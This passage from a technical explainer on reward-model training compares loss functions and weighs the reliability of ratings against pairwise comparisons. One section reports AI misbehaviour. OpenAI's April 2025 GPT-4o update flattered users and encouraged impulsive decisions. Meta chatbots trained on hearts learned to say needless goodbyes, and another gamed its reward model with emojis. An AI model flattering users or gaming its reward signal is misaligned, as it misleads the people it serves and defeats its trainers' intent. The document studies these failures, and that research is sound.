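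$$\ell = -s\log\sigma(r) - (1-s)\log(1-\sigma(r)), \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial r} = \sigma(r) - s$$

Here $\sigma(r)$ is the predicted chance of a good label, and the score $r$ is its log-odds, or logit. Suppose response A received a thumbs-up and response B a thumbs-down. If the model scores A at 1.2 and B at 0.7, it predicts a 77% chance of a thumbs-up for A and 67% for B. The gradients are −0.23 for A and 0.67 for B, so most of the update goes toward lowering B's score, because the model wrongly predicted a thumbs-up for B.

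This is the Bradley-Terry loss with a single response's score in place of the gap between two scores. It is equivalent to comparing every response with an imaginary one whose score is always 0. If 80% of users approve of a response, its ideal score is $\ln 4$, or about 1.39, which is also the ideal gap between two responses after an 80–20 vote. But the score measures approval, and people may choose one response more often than another even if 80% of users approve of each.

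Positive labels are often scarce, so developers raise their share of the training data. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen et al., 2025) describes a reward model at Meta that predicts whether a user will react to a chatbot's message with a heart. About 0.1% of messages get one, and the team raised the share to 10% in its training data. That multiplies the odds of a heart by 111 and adds $\ln 111$, or about 4.7, to every ideal score. The order of the responses and the gaps between their scores stay the same, but $\sigma(r)$ overstates the real chance of a heart unless developers subtract 4.7 from $r$ first.

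### Ratings as ordered categories

Ordinal losses use the order of the ratings without assuming that the steps between them are equal. Statisticians have used them for decades, and Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, set out the main versions before adapting them to reward models. Each response still gets one score. Four thresholds, $\zeta_1 < \zeta_2 < \zeta_3 < \zeta_4$, divide the line of possible scores into five stretches, one for each rating from 1 to 5, and training learns the thresholds together with the scores. In the ordered logit model, the chance of a rating of $k$ or lower is

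$$P(\text{rating} \le k) = \sigma(\zeta_k - r)$$

The chance of exactly $z$ is the difference between two neighbouring values, and the loss is its negative logarithm:

$$\ell = -\log\big[\sigma(\zeta_z - r) - \sigma(\zeta_{z-1} - r)\big]$$

with $\zeta_0 = -\infty$ and $\zeta_5 = \infty$. The gradient simplifies to

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial r} = P(\text{rating} > z) - P(\text{rating} < z)$$

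So training raises the score when the model gives more probability to ratings below the labeller's than to ratings above it, and lowers the score when the reverse is true. With thresholds at −3, −1, 1 and 3, a score of 1.2 gives response A a 45% chance of a rating below 4 and a 14% chance of a 5. The labeller rated it 4, so the gradient is 0.14 − 0.45 = −0.31. A negative gradient means that training raises the score. The table compares all the losses on this pair.

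| Loss | Labels for A and B | Gradient for A | Gradient for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise | A is better | −0.38 | 0.38 |
| Squared error | 4 and 2 | −5.6 | −2.6 |
| Binary cross-entropy | good and bad | −0.23 | 0.67 |
| Ordered logit | 4 and 2 | −0.31 | 0.82 |

A rating of 4 pulls the score towards the midpoint between its two thresholds, which is 2 here. A rating of 5 has no upper threshold, so it pushes the score up without limit, as a single comparison label does.

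The all-threshold loss treats each threshold as a separate yes-or-no question (is the rating above 1, above 2, and so on) and adds up the cross-entropies:

$$\ell = -\sum_{l<z}\log\sigma(r-\zeta_l) - \sum_{l\ge z}\log\sigma(\zeta_l - r)$$

Large errors have more weight in this loss than in the ordered logit model. For a response that someone rated 5 but the reward model scores at −4, the gradient is −3.7 rather than −1.0, because the score is on the wrong side of all four thresholds.

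Afsharrad and colleagues apply both losses to labels such as "slightly better" and "significantly better". Their method is pairwise because it uses the gap between two responses' rewards instead of a single response's score. It learns thresholds to replace the margins that Meta set by hand for Llama 2. On held-out pairs, it predicted the strength of preference to within one level about 85% of the time. The authors also prove that if the model places every training example between the correct thresholds, the scores and thresholds can grow together without limit, so the loss needs a penalty on their size. The same argument holds for ratings of single responses.

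*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* combines pointwise outputs with a pairwise loss. Its model takes one response and returns a probability for every rating on a scale, and its basic loss is computed from the probability that the chosen response's rating exceeds the rejected one's. On a three-point scale, suppose the chosen response has probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 for ratings 1, 2 and 3, and the rejected one has 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The chosen response then has the higher rating with probability $0.3 \times 0.5 + 0.6 \times 0.8 = 0.63$.

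Since that loss depends only on which rating is higher, the paper adds labels of "good", "normal" and "bad" for single responses, which push the probability into the matching part of the scale. The labels changed accuracy on comparisons only slightly. Across four benchmarks, accuracy rose on two at every model size, fell on RewardBench at every size, and fell on the fourth at all but the largest size. Unlike a single score, the output distribution can distinguish a response that half the raters love and half hate from one that everybody finds mediocre, even when the average ratings are the same.

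### Turning comparisons into pointwise labels

A team with only comparison labels can still use a pointwise loss. Sun and colleagues propose splitting each pair into two records, labeling the winner 1 and the loser 0, and training an ordinary classifier on them as if they were independent. The classifier's logit then serves as the reward.

Their justification again depends on getting the order right. A classifier that labels both members of a pair correctly also orders them correctly, so the share of pairs it misorders cannot exceed the sum of its error rates on winners and losers. The Bradley-Terry loss ensures that swapping two responses flips the prediction. A classifier has to learn this from the data, but it can be any standard classifier, including the decision-tree methods that Sun and colleagues also tried.

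The classifier estimates the chance that a response wins, whoever its opponent was. If response $i$ has true reward $r_i$ and its opponents $j$ come at random from some pool, that chance is the average of $\sigma(r_i - r_j)$ over the pool. Sun and colleagues use Jensen's inequality to show that

$$\text{logit}\,P(i \text{ wins}) \ge r_i - \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{r_j}\big]$$

The last term is the same for all responses if they all face the same pool. This is only a lower bound, so it does not prove that the scores rank the responses correctly. They do when the pool is shared, because a better response is more likely to beat any given opponent and therefore has a higher average chance of winning.

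Everything therefore depends on the opponents. Consider four responses of true quality 4, 3, 2 and 1, and suppose that 4 meets 3 and 2 meets 1. If the better response always wins, the training labels are:

| True quality | Opponent | Classifier's label |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 1 (good) |
| 3 | 4 | 0 (bad) |
| 2 | 1 | 1 (good) |
| 1 | 2 | 0 (bad) |

The classifier learns that the response worth 2 is good and the one worth 3 is bad. The pairwise loss receives only "4 beats 3" and "2 beats 1", which are both true, and no label comparing 3 with 2. The classifier makes the same error when the better response sometimes loses. If the wins follow the Bradley-Terry model with these qualities as rewards, the better response in each pair wins 73% of the time, and the classifier's ideal scores for the responses worth 4, 3, 2 and 1 are 1, −1, 1 and −1. The response worth 2 then scores two points higher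 than the one worth 3, however many labels the team collects.

Shared features can reduce the harm from misleading labels. If the classifier's only input were the quality itself, fitting the four labels in the table would give a slope of about 0.9 and rank all four responses correctly, because the responses with qualities 4 and 1 are further from the middle than those with 3 and 2 and so have more influence on the slope. But a large network has enough features to fit the misleading labels too.

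Random pairing removes the problem. Suppose every response is compared with responses drawn at random from a large pool in which the four qualities are equally common. The chances of winning are then 77%, 60%, 40% and 23%, and the ideal scores are 1.19, 0.39, −0.39 and −1.19. The order is right, although the gaps have shrunk from 1 to about 0.8. A full ranking of the responses to a prompt also works, because each response is compared with all the others. The best of four wins three comparisons, the second-best wins two, and so on.

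In most preference data, both responses answer the same prompt and come from the same model or mix of models, so each is compared with a random response to that prompt. This is enough to order the responses to one prompt, but not to put responses to different prompts on one scale. If responses of quality 4 and 3 answer an easy question and responses of quality 2 and 1 answer a hard one, the classifier ranks each pair correctly only if it can tell from the prompt how good the competing responses were.

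The condition fails when a response's quality is correlated with its opponent's. A team that collects data over many months may pair weak responses with weak ones at first and strong with strong later, so that the losers of the last batch are better than the winners of the first. Deliberately matching responses on quality also breaks the condition. Sun and colleagues themselves advise having people compare responses fairly close in quality, which suits the Bradley-Terry loss, but following that advice by matching responses would give the classifier misleading labels.

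Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, also propose pairing responses at random across prompts, which would avoid this problem by giving every response the same pool of opponents. They argue that neither method requires both responses to answer the same prompt. They also prove that, for bell-shaped distributions of quality, such pairs differ more on average and so produce fewer labelling errors. They tested the idea with an existing reward model in place of human annotators, so the experiments don't show whether people can sensibly compare responses to unrelated prompts, such as a poem and a tax calculation. In the same experiments, the classifier coped better with wrong labels, but the Bradley-Terry loss did better when fewer than about 10% of labels were wrong. The standard same-prompt pairs were random draws from one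 model, the arrangement that suits the classifier best.

### Uneven raters, uneven prompts and bunched scores

Human ratings also depend on how strict the rater is. Suppose a strict rater gives leap-year response A a 3, and a lenient rater gives response B, which is worse, a 4. Squared error then trains the model to score B above A. If one person had rated both, her strictness would have shifted both ratings equally, and the difference between them would not have changed.

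The usual correction is to normalise each rater's scores by subtracting her average rating and dividing by her standard deviation. If the strict rater averages 2.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5, her 3 becomes +1. If the lenient rater averages 4.2 with a standard deviation of 0.8, his 4 becomes −0.25, and A is ahead again. This works only if the raters saw equally good batches of responses. If a rater's average is low because she happened to receive poor responses, normalising will wrongly raise her ratings.

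It also needs enough ratings from each person. HelpSteer2 had about 1,000 annotators and kept roughly three ratings for each of its 21,362 responses, or about 64 per annotator. The helpfulness scores have a standard deviation of 1.27, so an average of 64 ratings has a standard error of about 0.16 points, which is good enough. With 12 ratings, it would be 0.37. A more careful method estimates each rater's leniency as an extra parameter while fitting the reward model, which accounts for the quality of the responses each person rated. In an ordinal loss, each rater can have separate thresholds.

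Wang and colleagues also worked on the ratings themselves:

- At least three people rated each response, and two more joined when the first three differed by more than 2 points on helpfulness. The team kept the three ratings that agreed best.
- Annotators rated both responses to a prompt one after the other, so that a much better response would get a much higher score.
- The team dropped prompts on which raters still differed by more than 2 points, about 10% of the samples. Over the whole project, it and its vendor discarded about half of all the annotations.

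These steps raised agreement between raters considerably. They also made the data less purely pointwise, since a person who rates B right after A is partly comparing them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that discarding disputed responses removes real differences of taste along with the mistakes.

Some prompts attract higher ratings than others whatever the response. A developer can subtract the average rating for each prompt, but with two responses per prompt, doing the same to the scores turns squared error into

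$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\Delta - (t_A - t_B)\big)^2$$

where $\Delta$ is A's score minus B's. This is a pairwise loss, so the full correction for prompts gives up the pointwise form.

Ratings can also bunch at one end of the scale. In HelpSteer2 the average coherence score was 3.64 out of 4, up from 3.30 in the first HelpSteer dataset, because newer language models rarely produce incoherent text. A model that predicted 3.64 for every response would have an average squared error of 0.42, compared with 1.61 for predicting the average helpfulness score every time, so the coherence ratings leave little for a model to learn. Learned thresholds allow for uneven spacing between the ratings, but no loss can recover a difference between two responses that both received the top mark. A finer scale at the top or a direct comparison might capture that difference.

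### Labels from real users

Chatbot users produce far more absolute labels than any team of annotators. OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 is the best-known case of problems from using these labels. The company rolled it out on 24 and 25 April, when GPT-4o was the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April.

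According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It adds that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers and so probably amplified the shift. In its first post on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said the update had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

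The thumbs votes were therefore probably one of several contributors to the sycophancy. Measuring their share would require a run that left out the thumbs signal but kept the other changes, and OpenAI reported no such run.

Han and colleagues' results are more detailed because they varied the reward model's weight. They chose hearts over thumbs-up because hearts correlated more strongly with users coming back. A rise of ten percentage points in a new user's share of hearts was associated with 8% higher odds of returning in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. The model predicted hearts well; across ten versions of the chatbot, its average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in the live rate of hearts.

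The team then trained three chatbots that differed only in how much this model counted beside rewards for helpfulness and safety:

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts from users | Average helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | 1.53 | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 2.8% |

Both chatbots trained for hearts became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. The one with the higher weight sometimes said goodbye at every turn, even to users who had not finished. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart, because people tend to leave one as they end a conversation.

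These episodes depart from standard practice in two ways, because the labels are absolute instead of comparative and come from users instead of trained annotators. Han and colleagues tested the first change alone in a smaller experiment that kept the labellers fixed. They took a public set of comparisons on helpfulness, kept one random response from each pair, and marked it 1 if it had won and 0 if it had lost. A classifier trained on these single responses was about 3% less accurate at ranking pairs than a Bradley-Terry model trained on the full pairs, and the gap narrowed as the data grew. Some of the gap may come from discarding half of the responses. Changing the format alone therefore did little harm to accuracy. HelpSteer2 also shows that absolute labels from careful annotators can train a strong reward model.

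The format probably explains much of the "bye" problem. A heart at the end of a chat depends on when the message was sent as well as what it said. If users had compared two messages at the same point in the conversation, the timing would have been the same for both, and users would have had to prefer a needless goodbye to a real answer for the goodbye to be favored.

Other faults seem to come from the users' own preferences. Han and colleagues found that their model sometimes penalised proper refusals, since people seldom react with a heart when the chatbot refuses a request, and that it was poor at telling true statements from false ones. It isn't clear that comparisons would help with either fault. Someone who wants a forbidden answer would probably also choose it over a refusal, and someone who misses an error in one response may also miss it when comparing two. Flattery may also come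 from users' preferences. OpenAI's tests before the launch used side-by-side preferences as well as thumbs and usage patterns, and the users who tried the new model seemed to like it. The company did not report the side-by-side results separately, so this is only weak evidence that flattery has more to do with the people giving the labels than with the form of the labels.

Nie and colleagues, who work on Meta's chat characters, tried five kinds of such signals, including hearts and written feedback, but kept only the predictions of a thumbs-up and of a continued conversation. These helped to select examples for fine-tuning, and the team regards their use in reinforcement learning as an open problem. The team relied on trained annotators' comparisons, but this did not prevent reward hacking. With version 12 of the chatbot, a reward model trained on such comparisons scored the new responses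 above the old ones on 70.7% of user prompts, well above the usual 50 to 65%. The share of responses with emojis jumped, and engagement depth fell by 2.9% in the live test.

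## How reliably people rate and compare

Several studies have collected both comparisons and ratings on the same material, and they find that comparisons have a smaller advantage than is often claimed. Teams that collect comparisons often argue that people find it easier to say which of two responses is better than to place one response on a scale, so comparisons should be more consistent than ratings. This idea goes back to Thurstone.

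### Measuring agreement

The share of labels on which two people agree is a poor measure of consistency, because people also agree by luck. Suppose two labellers each compare 100 pairs and give the same answer on 80. If each picks the first response half the time, they would agree on about 50 pairs by guessing. *Cohen's kappa* measures how much of the remaining distance to full agreement they covered:

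$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. In the example, kappa is (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If both labellers had picked the first response 90% of the time, the agreement expected by chance would have been 82%, and the same 80 matches would give a kappa of −0.11.

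Annotators can agree on almost every label and still do no better than chance. Two annotators who checked the materials for *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark on when a chatbot should use what it remembers about a user, agreed on 97.75% of one set of judgements. Both chose one answer so often that they would have agreed on 97.77% by chance, so kappa was −0.01.

For graded labels, researchers often use quadratic-weighted kappa, which penalises a disagreement by the square of its size. On a scale from 0 to 4, a 0 against a 4 counts 16 times as much as a 3 against a 4. Like this kappa, Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, and it can handle any number of labellers, including those who skipped some items.

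Both statistics depend on how varied the material is. In HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues first measured a kappa of 0.465 for helpfulness but only 0.169 for coherence, where nearly every response deserved a high mark. Neither statistic measures whether the labels are right, since labellers who are all misled by confident but wrong responses still agree very well.

### Both formats on the same material

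*Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler, 2018) compares the two kinds of label on 400 German sentences from TED talks, each with two machine translations into English. Sixteen students rated the 800 translations one at a time from 1 to 5, and 14 students chose between the two translations of each sentence. Agreement between raters was nearly the same for ratings (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.231) and comparisons (0.239). Normalising each rater's scores, a correction with no equivalent for comparisons, raised alpha for the ratings to 0.282.

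The students also saw some items twice. Their agreement with their own earlier answers, measured by alpha, was 0.51 for comparisons and 0.40 for ratings, but with so few students the difference was not statistically significant. They found comparing slightly easier than rating, scoring them 5.7 and 4.8 on a scale where 10 meant very easy.

Either ratings or comparisons could be more reliable, depending on how the data were filtered. When Kreutzer and colleagues kept only the students who were most consistent with themselves, alpha rose to 0.506 for the eight remaining raters and 0.391 for the five remaining comparers. When they instead dropped the most disputed translations, keeping at least 70%, alpha was 0.352 for comparisons and 0.324 for ratings. Even the larger gap, from filtering students, is hard to interpret because the cut-offs differed between the formats.

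Kreutzer and colleagues got a better reward model from the ratings than from the comparisons. They fitted one network to the ratings with squared error and another to the comparisons with the Bradley-Terry loss, then tested how well each ranked new translations by the number of edits needed to match a human reference. The rank correlation was 0.22 for the ratings model and 0.13 for the comparison model. With data from only the most consistent students, the correlations were 0.23 and 0.13. A translation system trained against the ratings model gained 1.1 points of BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with reference translations, compared with 0.8 for the comparison model.

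The ratings model also did better when a formula supplied the labels instead of people, with a correlation of 0.26 against 0.13, so its advantage with human labels can't be credited to more reliable raters. The ratings gave the network 800 numerical targets, while the comparisons gave it 400 preferences. Both correlations are low, and the team suspected that the networks had overfitted such a small dataset.

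Two later studies had the same people label in both formats. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) had three professional translators mark the errors in one translation at a time, which gives each translation a score, and also judge which of two translations was better. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 15 experts rate 150 Chinese paintings from 1 to 5 and then compare them in pairs. Both teams converted the scores into "A is better", "tie" or "B is better" before measuring agreement, so both formats used the same three labels.

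| Study | Alpha, one item at a time | Alpha, comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Kreutzer and colleagues, translations | 0.231 | 0.239 |
| Song and colleagues, Chinese to English | 0.218 | 0.238 |
| Song and colleagues, English to German | 0.235 | 0.240 |
| Zhao and colleagues, paintings | 0.309 | 0.373 |

Comparisons are more reliable than ratings in every case, but the difference is more than trivial only for the paintings. All five experts agreed on 42% of the painting pairs when they compared them directly and on 29% when the order came from their ratings. The experts used the rating scale very differently, with average scores ranging from 2.30 to 3.65, even though they could look at reference paintings for each level throughout.

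Part of that gap may come from the conversion. If two experts both slightly prefer painting A, one may score the pair 4 and 3 and the other 4 and 4, which counts as a disagreement. The experts also rated the paintings first and compared them after two days' rest, so they knew the paintings better by then.

Song and colleagues tried a third arrangement, in which the translators saw two translations side by side but still marked the errors in each. This raised alpha to 0.359 for English to German, well above the other two methods, and for Chinese to English it reached 0.251. The translators also marked errors that occurred in both translations more consistently, with the rate rising from 27% to 68% for Chinese to English and from 45% to 79% for English to German. Much of the benefit people attribute to comparison labels may therefore come from seeing both responses, which a team can arrange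 while still collecting absolute labels. HelpSteer2's annotators, who rated both responses to a prompt one after the other, probably got some of this benefit.

### When ratings and comparisons contradict each other

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, asked crowd workers to rate each response in 500 pairs separately on a scale from 1 to 7. Other workers compared the two responses in each pair and could call them equal. The order implied by the ratings matched the comparisons in 41% of the pairs. Chance would have produced 33%, so kappa is about 0.11.

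The paper reports that ratings and rankings disagree about 60% of the time. Most of these disagreements are pairs where one format had a winner and the other a tie, which make up 45% of all pairs. The two formats gave opposite winners in only 14% of all pairs, but that is still about a third of the 41.5% in which both had a winner.

Much of this is probably ordinary disagreement between people. Bansal and colleagues found that one worker's comparisons agreed with the majority of three others 62.7% of the time, with half credit when only one side called a tie. By the same measure, the ratings and comparisons agreed 63.1% of the time, so changing the format produced about as much disagreement as changing the person. The format may still have some effect, because the ratings and comparisons each pooled three workers' labels, which should have reduced the noise. GPT-3.5's own ratings and comparisons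 were also consistent on only 42% of pairs.

Bansal and colleagues asked some workers to explain their choices. In one case, workers who compared two responses favoured the denser one and found the other dull, while those who rated the dense response on its own marked it down for not following the instructions. Comparing two responses draws attention to whatever differs between them, and less to the task than rating does.

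*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang et al.) reports a correlation of 0.90 between the strength of preference for a response and its lead in helpfulness ratings. The annotators rated both responses and then chose between them in the same task, and someone who has just given A a 4 and B a 2 is unlikely to choose B. The correlation therefore shows that people can give both labels coherently in one sitting, but it is weak evidence that one group's ratings would agree with another group's choices.

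The comparisons did add information. Annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness ratings. On a five-point scale, two responses can both deserve a 3 even though one is better. Some of the consistent preferences may be due to chance, however, because annotators could not call two valid responses equally good. Three people who saw no difference and guessed would all pick the same response a quarter of the time.

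### What filtering does to kappa

The agreement figures for *HelpSteer2-Preference* seem to favour comparisons clearly:

| Labels | As first collected | After removing outliers and disputed items | After also dropping near-ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 0.489 | 0.843 | 0.878 |
| Helpfulness ratings | 0.465 | 0.791 | (no such step) |

Wang and colleagues point out that 0.878 is higher than the 0.791 for helpfulness. But the filtering followed the same rules as for the HelpSteer2 ratings, and these select for agreement. They keep only the three closest judgements of each pair and drop the pairs on which even those are far apart. Such a rule can raise kappa greatly. If five people each chose between two responses by tossing a coin, at least three would always agree, so keeping the three closest judgements would give perfect agreement on labels that contain no information.

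The last step removed the 22% of samples whose average preference rounded to zero. A typical case is two annotators who slightly prefer A and one who slightly prefers B. People find it hardest to agree on such pairs, and the ratings went through no equivalent step. The final kappas therefore describe two cleaned datasets and don't show which format people use more consistently. The figures before filtering are a fairer comparison and differ by only 0.024, though even that comparison is rough because the 0.465 dates from before the team clarified its rating guidelines.

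Agreement is lower in less filtered data. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports a kappa of 0.268 for the comparisons in MultiPref, a dataset with four annotators per pair, and 0.389 for preferences derived from individual HelpSteer2 ratings. Agreement is higher for the ratings here, but the prompts and annotators also differ, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of format either.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports a kappa of 0.890 for a larger set of comparisons by over 6,400 annotators, after the same kind of filtering. An independent check needs labels that were not used in the filtering or in forming the final label. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) comes closer by withholding one annotator at a time and predicting that person's choice from the others. Agreement was 3.65 percentage points higher where the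 other annotators' preferences were strong than where they were weak. When the analysis reused the annotations that had formed the label, agreement was 100% at every strength, and the paper rightly disregards that figure.

HelpSteer3 also shows that comparisons can have the same scale problems as ratings when annotators record how strong their preference is. Annotators from one vendor mostly chose "better", while those from another, who handled the multilingual prompts, more often chose "slightly better". The team thinks the vendors may have trained people differently, though the multilingual prompts may also have been easier, so that the responses differed less.

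### Less information, but perhaps less noise

Even with equal agreement, the two formats would not be equally useful, because a pair of ratings implies a comparison and also contains more information. Processing data cannot add information about their source (a theorem called the data-processing inequality), so it seems that ratings are always at least as good as comparisons.

Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, pointed out that this argument assumes people compare two items by rating each one in their heads and then comparing the ratings. If people compare in some more accurate way, a direct comparison contains information that their ratings lack.

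Shah and colleagues tested how reliably people rate and compare using seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each task had 100 participants, who were randomly assigned to either rate or compare. The researchers converted the ratings into comparisons and counted errors. For the tagline and image relevance tasks, which have no correct answer, they counted how often people disagreed.

| Task | Error, comparisons | Error, ratings | Median time, comparisons | Median time, ratings |
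|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Spelling mistakes in a text | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Relevance of image results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |
| Product taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |

Comparisons had fewer errors than ratings in every task, so people were not just rating each item privately and then ordering the ratings. But the advantage was largest for physical quantities that few people can estimate in numbers, and small for judging taglines, probably the closest of the seven tasks to judging a chatbot's response.

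Whether the lower noise in comparisons makes up for their giving less information depends on the ratio between the two noise levels. Shah and colleagues proved that with $n$ judgements of $d$ items, the average squared error per item is $d\sigma_c^2/n$ for ratings, where $\sigma_c$ is the standard deviation of the noise in one rating. For comparisons with noise $\sigma_o$, it is $d\sigma_o^2/n$ times a factor that depends on how far apart the items are. Both errors shrink at the same rate as $n$ grows, so collecting more labels does not change which format is better. The theorem gives no usable threshold for the noise ratio, because its upper bound on the factor is at least 400,000 times its lower bound.

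A calculation for a single pair gives a better idea of the threshold. Suppose the noise is Gaussian and we want to estimate the gap in quality between two responses. One rating of each gives an estimate with variance $2\sigma_c^2$. One comparison of two nearly equal responses is worth a measurement with variance $\frac{\pi}{2}\sigma_o^2$, so it is more informative when

$$\sigma_o < \sqrt{4/\pi}\;\sigma_c \approx 1.13\,\sigma_c$$

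If people compared two responses by privately rating each and subtracting, the noise in a comparison, $\sigma_o$, would be $\sqrt{2}$ times the noise in a single rating, $\sigma_c$, and ratings would be more useful. Direct comparison has to remove about 20% of that comparison noise to be as useful as ratings. It has to remove about 64% for a pair in which the better response wins 98% of the time, because the outcome is almost known in advance. When different people rate the two responses, differences in their strictness add noise to the ratings, which reduces how much noise direct comparison has to remove.

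Shah and colleagues also combined the answers of five people per format in three of the tasks. For city distances, the squared error was 0.330 with ratings and 0.168 with comparisons. For spelling mistakes, where the two error rates were close, ratings had a slightly lower squared error, 0.350 against 0.358. But comparisons gave a better ranking in all three tasks. Even for spelling, the rank correlation with the truth was 0.28 with comparisons and 0.13 with ratings. This favours comparisons when only the order of the responses matters, as in best-of-n.

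Shah and colleagues recommend collecting a small sample of both ratings and comparisons on questions with known answers, measuring the noise in each, and then choosing between the two formats. Questions about helpfulness have no known answers, but a team could estimate the noise by asking several people to label the same responses, and some of them to do so twice.

A team can also use both formats. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (Goldberger and Rudi, 2026) studies how to find the best few items in a large pool on a limited budget. Its method can start with thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings to sort the pool roughly, then use comparisons to separate the close contenders. Ratings come first because early comparisons are often wasted, for instance on two bad items. In simulations, the method beat the few existing alternatives.

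### Time per label

Shah and colleagues' table shows much shorter times for comparisons than for ratings, but the comparison version presented the same questions in pairs, so participants had fewer answers to give. Other measurements show a smaller advantage. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) timed eight people and found no significant difference, with ratings taking about 10 seconds each. Song and colleagues estimate that choosing the better translation costs about a third less than marking errors, but marking errors takes more work than giving a rating.

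The total time depends more on the number of pairs compared than on how long each comparison takes. Zhao and colleagues' experts spent about 7 hours rating paintings and 108 hours comparing them. Comparing a pair took only slightly longer than rating a painting, averaging 42 seconds against 34, but there were 12 times as many pairs as paintings. The 50 paintings in each category form 1,225 pairs, and the experts compared half of them. Reward-model datasets avoid this extra work because they usually have only two responses per prompt.

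Annotators probably spend most of their time reading when responses are long. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators needed 419 seconds to choose between two long answers to a difficult question, and 455 seconds, only 9% more, when they also had to mark individual passages in both answers. Asking annotators to rate both responses as well as compare them should therefore add little time, although a person who gives both kinds of label in one sitting will tend to make them match.

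## What the fitted scores mean

The meaning of a reward model's score for a response depends on the loss used in training. With a pointwise loss, a single score can be read on the scale of the labels, while with a pairwise loss only the difference between two scores for the same prompt has a definite meaning.

### The prompt-only offset

The pairwise loss ignores any number added to the scores of all responses to one prompt. That number is a *prompt-only offset*, $C(x)$, and it can take a different value for every prompt. It cancels from the gap:

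$$\big(r(x,y_{\text{chosen}}) + C(x)\big) - \big(r(x,y_{\text{rejected}}) + C(x)\big) = \Delta$$

The margin and scaled losses ignore it too.

Suppose a reward model gives the leap-year responses A and B scores of 2 and 0.6, and gives two translations of a menu scores of 1 and −0.4. Both gaps are 1.4, so on each prompt the model predicts that about 80% of labellers would choose the higher-scoring response. Subtracting 3 from both leap-year scores would change them to −1 and −2.4 without changing the loss on any pair. A would then score lower than the higher-scoring translation instead of above it, so the training data can't determine which of those two is the better answer.

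A trained model still has a particular offset for each prompt, which comes partly from its starting weights and partly from the features it learned to reward within prompts. If labellers tend to prefer responses with a worked example, then the responses to a prompt will all score highly when every one of them contains a worked example. Those high scores might happen to track quality, but same-prompt labels can't show whether they do.

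Sun and colleagues prove that the scores approach the true rewards up to an additive constant, but their theorem controls only the score gaps within pairs like those in the training data. If the two responses in a pair always share a prompt, each prompt has its own constant.

Comparisons across prompts would constrain these constants relative to one another. Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, use such comparisons to stop the reward model from relying on how attractive an image looks. They pair one image with a correct and an incorrect caption, and train the model to score the image higher under the correct one. Because the image is the same in both cases, an image-only offset cancels but a prompt-only offset does not, so these pairs also constrain the relative levels of the two prompts.

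### Scores with a scale of their own

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang and colleagues report that their regression models' scores typically stay between 0 and 4, the range of the ratings, where 4 means perfectly helpful, 3 mostly helpful and 0 not helpful. Their best Bradley-Terry model's scores for RewardBench responses ranged from −33.50 to 2.654. That model began as a regression model on the 0-to-4 scale. The team then trained it with the scaled pairwise loss, which does not keep scores on that scale, and moved its weights further in the direction of that training.

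That range pools many prompts, so it doesn't show how much of the spread comes from offsets between prompts and how much from gaps between responses to the same prompt. If two responses to one prompt were 36 points apart, the model would be predicting odds of more than four quadrillion to one, which no realistic number of labellers could confirm.

Scores are usually called calibrated when, for example, responses that the model scores at 3 have an average human rating of 3. Training with squared error encourages this on material similar to the training data. Wang and colleagues call the regression scores well calibrated mainly because they stay in range, which is not evidence of calibration in this stricter sense. A pointwise model must also learn the general level of ratings for each prompt, which gives it an extra source of error.

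With binary cross-entropy, the score is the log-odds of a good label, so $\sigma(r)$ is the probability of that label. A single Bradley-Terry score doesn't give a probability in this way. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) therefore recommends adding a calibration layer for uses that need a confidence level, such as blocking unsafe responses or routing a request to another model. But a layer whose only input is the score cannot remove an offset that depends only on the prompt. If a good response to one prompt and a bad response to another both score 1, the layer returns the same probability for both. To correct this, the layer would also need the prompt as input and absolute labels to train on.

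### Which uses survive the offset

An offset that depends only on the prompt does not change which response best-of-$n$ selects, because all $n$ responses answer the same prompt and the offset shifts their scores equally.

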